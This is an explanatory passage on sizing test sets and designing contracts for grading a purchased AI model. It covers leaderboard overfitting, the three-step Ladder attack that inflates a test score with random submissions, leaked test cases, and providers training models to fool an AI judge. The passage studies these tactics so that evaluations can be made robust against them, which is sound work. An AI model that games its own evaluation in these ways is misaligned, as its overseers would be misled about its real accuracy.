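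The menu also requires the principal to know d and p. If she assumes too pessimistic a curve, the agent earns extra rent. Suppose the hospital's d is really 80 instead of 100 and only the provider discovers this. He can reach 90% with 2.56 million records, so he spends $160,000 and keeps $90,000 of the payment. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues expect him to find the curve harder to learn than θ, because a curve can have many more shapes.

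A large buyer could instead learn a good contract from past suppliers. Dütting, Feldman and colleagues (2024), in *The Pseudo-Dimension of Contracts*, calculate how many suppliers she would have to study. For each one, she needs to know what every level of effort would have cost and how likely it was to produce each result. About 1/ε² suppliers are enough to find a nearly optimal linear contract. If she can set a separate, capped payment for each of M possible results, she needs about (M + log(1/δ))/ε² suppliers, where δ is the probability of failure. With 738 test patients there are 739 possible scores, so at ε = 0.05 she needs about 300,000 suppliers, compared with about 1,200 for a linear contract. If payments have no cap, no finite number is enough. A buyer who sees only the results, and not the suppliers' costs and options, may need exponentially more data.

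*Learning Under Moral Hazard with Instrumental Regression and Generalized Method of Moments* (Zuo, 2026) estimates good contracts from observed signals when an agent divides hidden effort among several tasks. Instrumental regression needs something that affects the result only by changing the hidden action. A hospital might use differences in the rates it offered on past orders, as long as it didn't set higher rates for tasks it expected to be harder.

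## What makes the required test set larger in practice?

A test set of 738 patients is enough for the hospital to grade a model to within five percentage points only if several conditions hold, and the theorem of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues assumes the same ones. The provider must submit a single model and see no test results before finishing it. The patients must be drawn independently from the population on which the hospital will use the model, and their labels must be correct. If any of these conditions fails, the hospital may need several times as many test patients, and in some cases no number is enough.

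### Choosing the best of many models

If the provider submits k models and the hospital tests all of them on the same patients, the union bound replaces ln(2/δ) in the test size with ln(2k/δ), as it did when the hospital chose among candidate models itself. With 100 models and ε = δ = 0.05, the hospital needs 1,659 patients, a little more than twice the number for one model.

A hospital that ignores this increase can lose a lot. Under the finely tuned contract, which pays $335,000 if a model gets at least 659 of 738 patients right, a provider with one submission collects about 3.9 million records and barely covers his costs. If he can instead submit 100 models, and in the extreme case they are equally accurate and err independently, he profits most by collecting about 1.6 million records. Each model is then right 87.1% of the time and has less than a 5% chance of passing, but the chance that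 at least one passes is about 99%. His average profit is about $230,000, and the hospital's utility is 0.838, compared with a first-best utility of 0.875.

Models trained on the same records usually make many of the same mistakes, which limits what he can gain by picking the one that scores best. If 100 models with 87% accuracy made independent mistakes, the best score would be about 3.1 percentage points too high on average. It would be about 1.5 points too high if each pair of models disagreed on only 5% of patients.

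The hospital can adjust the lenient contract to allow for k submitted models. An honest provider still passes with probability at least 1 − q. A provider whose models all fall short has k chances to pass, so he passes with probability at most kq. If the hospital raises the payment from αn*/(1 − 2q) to αn*/(1 − (k + 1)q), the earlier proof still works, as long as the provider's models are equally accurate. The general test size becomes (8/ε²)·ln(4(k + 1)/ε). For 100 models and a loss of at most 0.05, that is about 28,800 patients, compared with 16,200 for one model.

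### Submissions that react to earlier scores

These formulas assume that the provider finishes all his models before he sees a score. If he changes his next model in response to earlier scores, that model depends on the test patients, and Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to it. Statisticians call this problem adaptive data analysis.

Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, describe an attack that needs no training data at all.

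1. The provider submits k models that give a fixed random answer for every patient.
2. He keeps those that score at least 50%.
3. He submits a model that gives the majority answer of the ones he kept.

Each of the models he keeps agrees with the hidden labels slightly more often than chance, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The final score exceeds 50% by an amount that grows like √(k/m), where k is the number of random models and m is the number of test patients. With 738 test patients, the normal approximation gives a score of about 58% after 100 random models, 71% after 738 and 90% after about 3,800. The final model is still right only half the time on new patients.

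An honest provider can do the same without meaning to. *The Everlasting Database* (2018) points out that people who test repeatedly tend to favour changes that improve the test result.

If the hospital reports exact scores, it therefore needs on the order of k/ε² patients. *Algorithmic Stability for Adaptive Data Analysis* (Bassily, Nissim and colleagues, 2015) shows that adding random noise to the scores reduces this to the order of √k/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors. The proof uses differential privacy, which limits how much any one patient's record can affect the reported scores.

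The square root comes from how the noise accumulates. Replacing one patient changes a score by at most 1/m, so if the noise has size ε, each score reveals roughly 1/(mε) of information about that patient. Because the noise is independent from score to score, these amounts add up like the steps of a random walk, and k scores together reveal about √k/(mε). The scores stay accurate to within about ε if this total is no more than about ε, which requires m to be at least about √k/ε².

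Blum and Hardt's remedy, the Ladder, publishes a new score only when it beats the previous best by at least a fixed step η. Since scores lie between 0 and 1, this can happen at most about 1/η times, so the provider learns little however often he submits. Each possible history of published scores leads to a fixed list of models, and the logarithm of the number of histories is about (1/η)·ln(k/η). A union bound over all the models on these lists, with η about equal to ε, gives a test size on the order of ln(km)/ε³.

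The table compares these rates at ε = 0.05, with all constants set to 1.

| How the provider chooses his models | Order of growth | 100 submissions | 10,000 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| In advance | ln(k)/ε² | 1,842 | 3,684 |
| After seeing exact scores | k/ε² | 40,000 | 4 million |
| After seeing noisy scores | √k/ε² | 4,000 | 40,000 |
| After seeing Ladder scores | ln(km)/ε³ | 131,000 | 170,000 |

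In a simulated attack on 4,000 test labels, the Ladder's scores showed only a small bias, while ordinary leaderboard scores were badly inflated. But by these rates, the Ladder needs fewer patients than noisy scores do only when there are hundreds of thousands of submissions. It also tracks only the best score so far, and a provider with several accounts can learn more from it. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) gives a test size of about M/ε³ for M accounts, ignoring logarithmic factors.

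With a threshold contract, the hospital can use a simpler solution: tell the provider only whether each model passed, and stop testing after the first pass. Before each new submission, the provider then knows only that all the earlier models failed, so he could have written down the whole sequence in advance. The hospital can therefore test at most k different models, and ln(2k/δ) applies again even though he can react to the results.

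Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) generalize this principle in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. If the published results fit into k bits, there are at most 2^k possible outcomes, and the union bound can cover them all. A hospital that kept testing after a pass would have to allow for every combination of passes and failures. For 100 submissions, it would need about 14,600 patients instead of 1,659.

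### What happens on real leaderboards

Public competitions have shown less overfitting than the theory allows. Blum and Hardt reran 1,785 submissions to a photo-quality competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts such contests, and found little overfitting to the 3,600 public test cases. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* compared public and final rankings in over a hundred Kaggle competitions and also found little evidence of substantial overfitting. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models with better scores on an old test set also did better on a new one, even though their developers had had more time to adapt to the old one. As its title suggests, one explanation is that competing models resemble one another.

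Kaggle entrants have a reason not to overfit, because a separate test set, used only once, decides the final ranking. A provider whose payment depends on a reused test set has an incentive to overfit to it.

Developers who submit models to Chatbot Arena are in a position more like his. This leaderboard ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there before releasing Llama 4. Developers with such access could publish their best result and withhold the rest. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, so they have a stake in the matter.

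To measure the advantage, the researchers submitted two identical copies of one model. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. The identical copies' scores had a margin of error of about 20 points either way. If that is a 95% margin, the best of 27 identical copies would score about 20 points too high on average. The researchers also simulated the gain from private testing, but their paper gives conflicting figures for it, 100 points with 10 variants and 50 points with 20.

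### Leaked test cases

Developers whose models appear on Chatbot Arena receive many of the questions that users ask. Singh and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of data and varied the share that came from the Arena. Raising this share from zero to 70% increased the win rate on ArenaHard, a test made of similar questions, from 23.5% to 49.9%, but helped little on other tasks. The gain came from practice on the same kind of question, so a developer can raise its score even without seeing the exact test.

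A model with true accuracy a that has memorised the exact test cases for a share s of the test patients scores a + s(1 − a) on average. A provider with an 85% model therefore needs only a third of the hospital's test patients to score 90%, and he saves $187,500 on records.

A larger test set doesn't help if the same share of it leaks. The hospital can instead compare the model's score on old test patients with its score on new ones. If the expected difference is five points, as it is here, about 680 patients of each kind are enough to detect it four times out of five.

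### Related test cases

Hospital records often come in groups, such as several visits by one patient. A model that gets one of these visits wrong will probably get others wrong too, so five related records tell the hospital less than five independent ones. Let ρ be the correlation between the model's results on two records from the same group. If every group contains g records, the variance of the score is larger than it would be for independent records by a factor of

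1 + (g − 1)ρ.

The hospital has to multiply its test size by this factor, which survey statisticians call the design effect. For groups of five records, it is 3 if ρ is 0.5 and 5 if ρ is 1, when a whole group provides only as much information as one record.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) calculated standard errors for Anthropic's models on three sets of questions, with and without allowing for groups. The last two columns of the table follow from his figures if the groups are equal in size.

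| Test | Questions | Groups | Increase in standard error | Implied ρ | Equivalent independent questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP (reading) | 9,622 | 588 | 3.05 times | 0.54 | 1,030 |
| MGSM (mathematics in many languages) | 2,500 | 250 | 1.88 times | 0.28 | 710 |
| RACE-H (reading) | 3,498 | 1,045 | 1.10 times | 0.09 | 2,890 |

In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 on GSM-Symbolic, which turns each mathematics problem into a template with many variants. The score on 100 problems had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. With ten templates, a 95% interval calculated as if the problems were independent contained the true score only 51% of the time.

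The correlation was only 0.037 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 software repositories, but 40 tasks from two repositories still provided only about as much information as 26 chosen at random.

A buyer can estimate the design effect from earlier results before collecting a test set. Qiu used ten earlier systems' public results on SWE-bench to predict the increase in standard deviation for a typical other system, and was within 3% when the tasks came from two or more repositories. Estimating the design effect from the test itself works badly if there are few groups. The 95% intervals from resampling whole groups contained the true score 85% of the time with ten templates, and never with a single repository.

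### Error bars on small tests

The usual 95% error bar extends 1.96·√(â(1 − â)/m) on either side of the measured accuracy â. It relies on the central limit theorem, which says that averages of many independent results are approximately normally distributed. Miller recommends this method, with an adjustment for groups of related questions, and suggests that new tests contain at least 1,000 questions. In his example, detecting a three-point difference between two models 80% of the time requires 969 questions.

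Many specialised tests are much smaller. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of up to 100 questions. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The version that adjusts for groups of questions also failed on small tests.

The problem is most obvious when a model gets every question right. For 20 correct answers out of 20, the usual formula, the normal approximation, gives 100% with no margin of error. Wilson's interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from about 84% to 100%. So does a Bayesian interval that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely. Both are easy to calculate, so there is little reason to use the normal approximation on a test of fewer than a few hundred cases. For larger tests, *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library that handles paired and grouped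 results.

### Wrong labels and different patients

Mistakes in the test labels bias the score. Suppose each label is wrong with probability w, independently of the model's own mistakes. For a decision with two options, a model with true accuracy a then has an expected score of

a(1 − 2w) + w.

If 5% of the test labels are wrong, a model that is 90% accurate scores 86% on average. On a test set of 2,400 patients, it would almost always fall below a required score of 87.9%, even though the provider did the work.

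A hospital that knows w, the fraction of wrong labels, can lower the passing threshold to match. It also needs more test patients, because label errors multiply the measured difference in accuracy between any two models by 1 − 2w. The required number of patients grows by a factor of 1/(1 − 2w)², which is 1.23 for 5% wrong labels and 2.8 for 20%.

When annotators are unreliable, one label per case is best for comparing models, according to *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. For example, if each annotator is wrong 20% of the time, a majority vote of three is wrong about 10% of the time. Using three annotators reduces the factor by which labelling errors enlarge the required test set from 2.8 to 1.6, but it triples the labels per patient. The hospital does better to label three times as many patients once each, if it has enough unlabelled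 records.

The score is also misleading if the test patients differ from those the model will serve. Suppose the model is right for 92% of ordinary patients and 72% of patients with rare conditions. If patients with rare conditions make up 10% of the test set but 20% of later patients, the score is 90% but the accuracy in use is 88%. The hospital can correct this by weighting the test results so that patients with rare conditions count for 20% of the score, which requires about 11% more test patients for the same precision.

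Reweighting works only for differences the hospital knows about. On SWE-bench, Qiu found that giving every repository the same chance of selection, regardless of how many tasks it had, lowered scores by three to four percentage points. Adjusting for task difficulty removed most of this bias.

If an unknown bias of up to b remains, only ε − b of the permitted error is left for chance. The test set must then be ε²/(ε − b)² times as large, and no test set is large enough once b reaches ε. With ε = 0.05 and b = 0.02, the required number of patients rises from 738 to 2,050.

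### Getting by with fewer labels

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so a buyer can reduce the variance of the score by asking each question several times, without paying for more labels. In an example from Miller, the chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Asking each question twice reduces the variance there by a third, and asking six times reduces it by five ninths. The reduction cannot exceed two thirds, because the choice of questions is still random.

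Choosing and weighting the questions more carefully reduces that remaining part. With 40 random SWE-bench tasks, the score had a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Grouping the tasks by difficulty and weighting each group properly lowered this to about 5.5, the same as using about 67 random tasks. Qiu also mentions tinyBenchmarks, a method that gets the same accuracy from fewer test items. But when payment depends on the score, the choice of items has to stay secret.

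The buyer can also let another AI model judge the answers. If she uses only the judge's scores, the judge's errors bias the result however many cases it grades. The usual correction adds a small random sample with human labels. The corrected score is the judge's average score on the large set, plus the average human score minus the judge's average score on the labelled sample. Suppose the judge marks 93% of 10,000 answers as correct. On 400 other cases with human labels, it marks 92% as correct, but the human labels mark only 89% as correct. The corrected score is 93% + (89% − 92%) = 90%.

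Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that, even with unlimited judge scores, n human labels are worth at most n/(1 − c²) human labels without a judge, where c is the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ones. If the judge agrees with the human scores at least half the time, but no more often than the tested model is right, they also prove that c² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the human labels.

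The saving is often smaller. Suppose the hospital's model is right 90% of the time, and the judge is equally reliable on right and wrong answers. If the judge is right 85% of the time, each human label is worth 1.35 labels used without a judge. If the judge is right 90% of the time, each is worth 1.64. At 95%, the judge is more accurate than the model, so the limit no longer applies, and each label is worth about 2.5.

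Dorner and colleagues tested the limit on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions, and MT-Bench. The gain stayed below two for right-or-wrong judgments, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. Letting a judge express uncertainty helped slightly.

The limit applies to unbiased estimates from a uniform random sample of cases. A judge can save more if checking an answer is much easier than producing it, or if there is plenty of data for training a specialised judge. Sampling separately from different groups of cases may also help a little. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate.

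A provider who is paid by the score may also train his model to get high scores from the judge. The correction remains unbiased if the human-labelled cases are chosen at random and kept secret. But this training would make the judge's scores correlate less with the human ones, so the hospital would need more human labels.

### A worked example

Suppose the provider can make 100 submissions, and the hospital's test records come in groups of five visits by the same patient. The calculation rests on these assumptions:

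- The 100 models are equally accurate, and their accuracy is exactly what the error curve gives for the number of records he collected.
- The hospital reveals only whether each model passed, and stops after the first pass.
- The groups are independent draws from the population on which the hospital will use the model, and ρ is 0.5 within each group.
- All test labels are correct, and no test records have leaked.
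- The hospital knows the error curve and the price of data, and the provider cares only about his expected profit.

Allowing 100 submissions raises the number of test records required for grading alone from 738 to 1,659. For a contract that limits the hospital's loss to 0.05, 2,400 records suffice with a single submission at the hospital's data bill of 0.025. With 100 submissions, replacing 2q with 101q and choosing the best margin again raises this to about 6,200 records, with a bar of 87.7% and a payment of about $282,000. If the records come in groups of five with a correlation of 0.5, both record counts triple.

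| Conditions | Grading to within five points, 95% confidence | Contract with a loss of at most 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| One submission, independent records | 738 | 2,400 |
| 100 submissions, independent records | 1,659 | 6,200 |
| 100 submissions, groups of five | 4,977 | 18,600 |
| The same, with an unknown bias of up to one point | 7,776 | 55,200 |

Tripling is an approximation, because the design effect describes the variance of the score and Hoeffding's inequality doesn't use the variance. A strict guarantee for any correlation within the groups takes 8,295 records for grading and 31,000 for the contract, five times as many as when the records are independent.

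The last row allows for errors in the labels or the population that could bias the test score by one percentage point in either direction. The hospital has to lower the bar by a point so that an honest provider doesn't fail because of the bias. If the bias instead raises the score, a model can pass while being two points worse than the hospital would otherwise allow. That leaves only 0.03 of the permitted loss for everything else, so the margin for chance has to be much narrower, which takes more records. At 50 cents a record, the cost of the test rises from $9,300 to $27,600.
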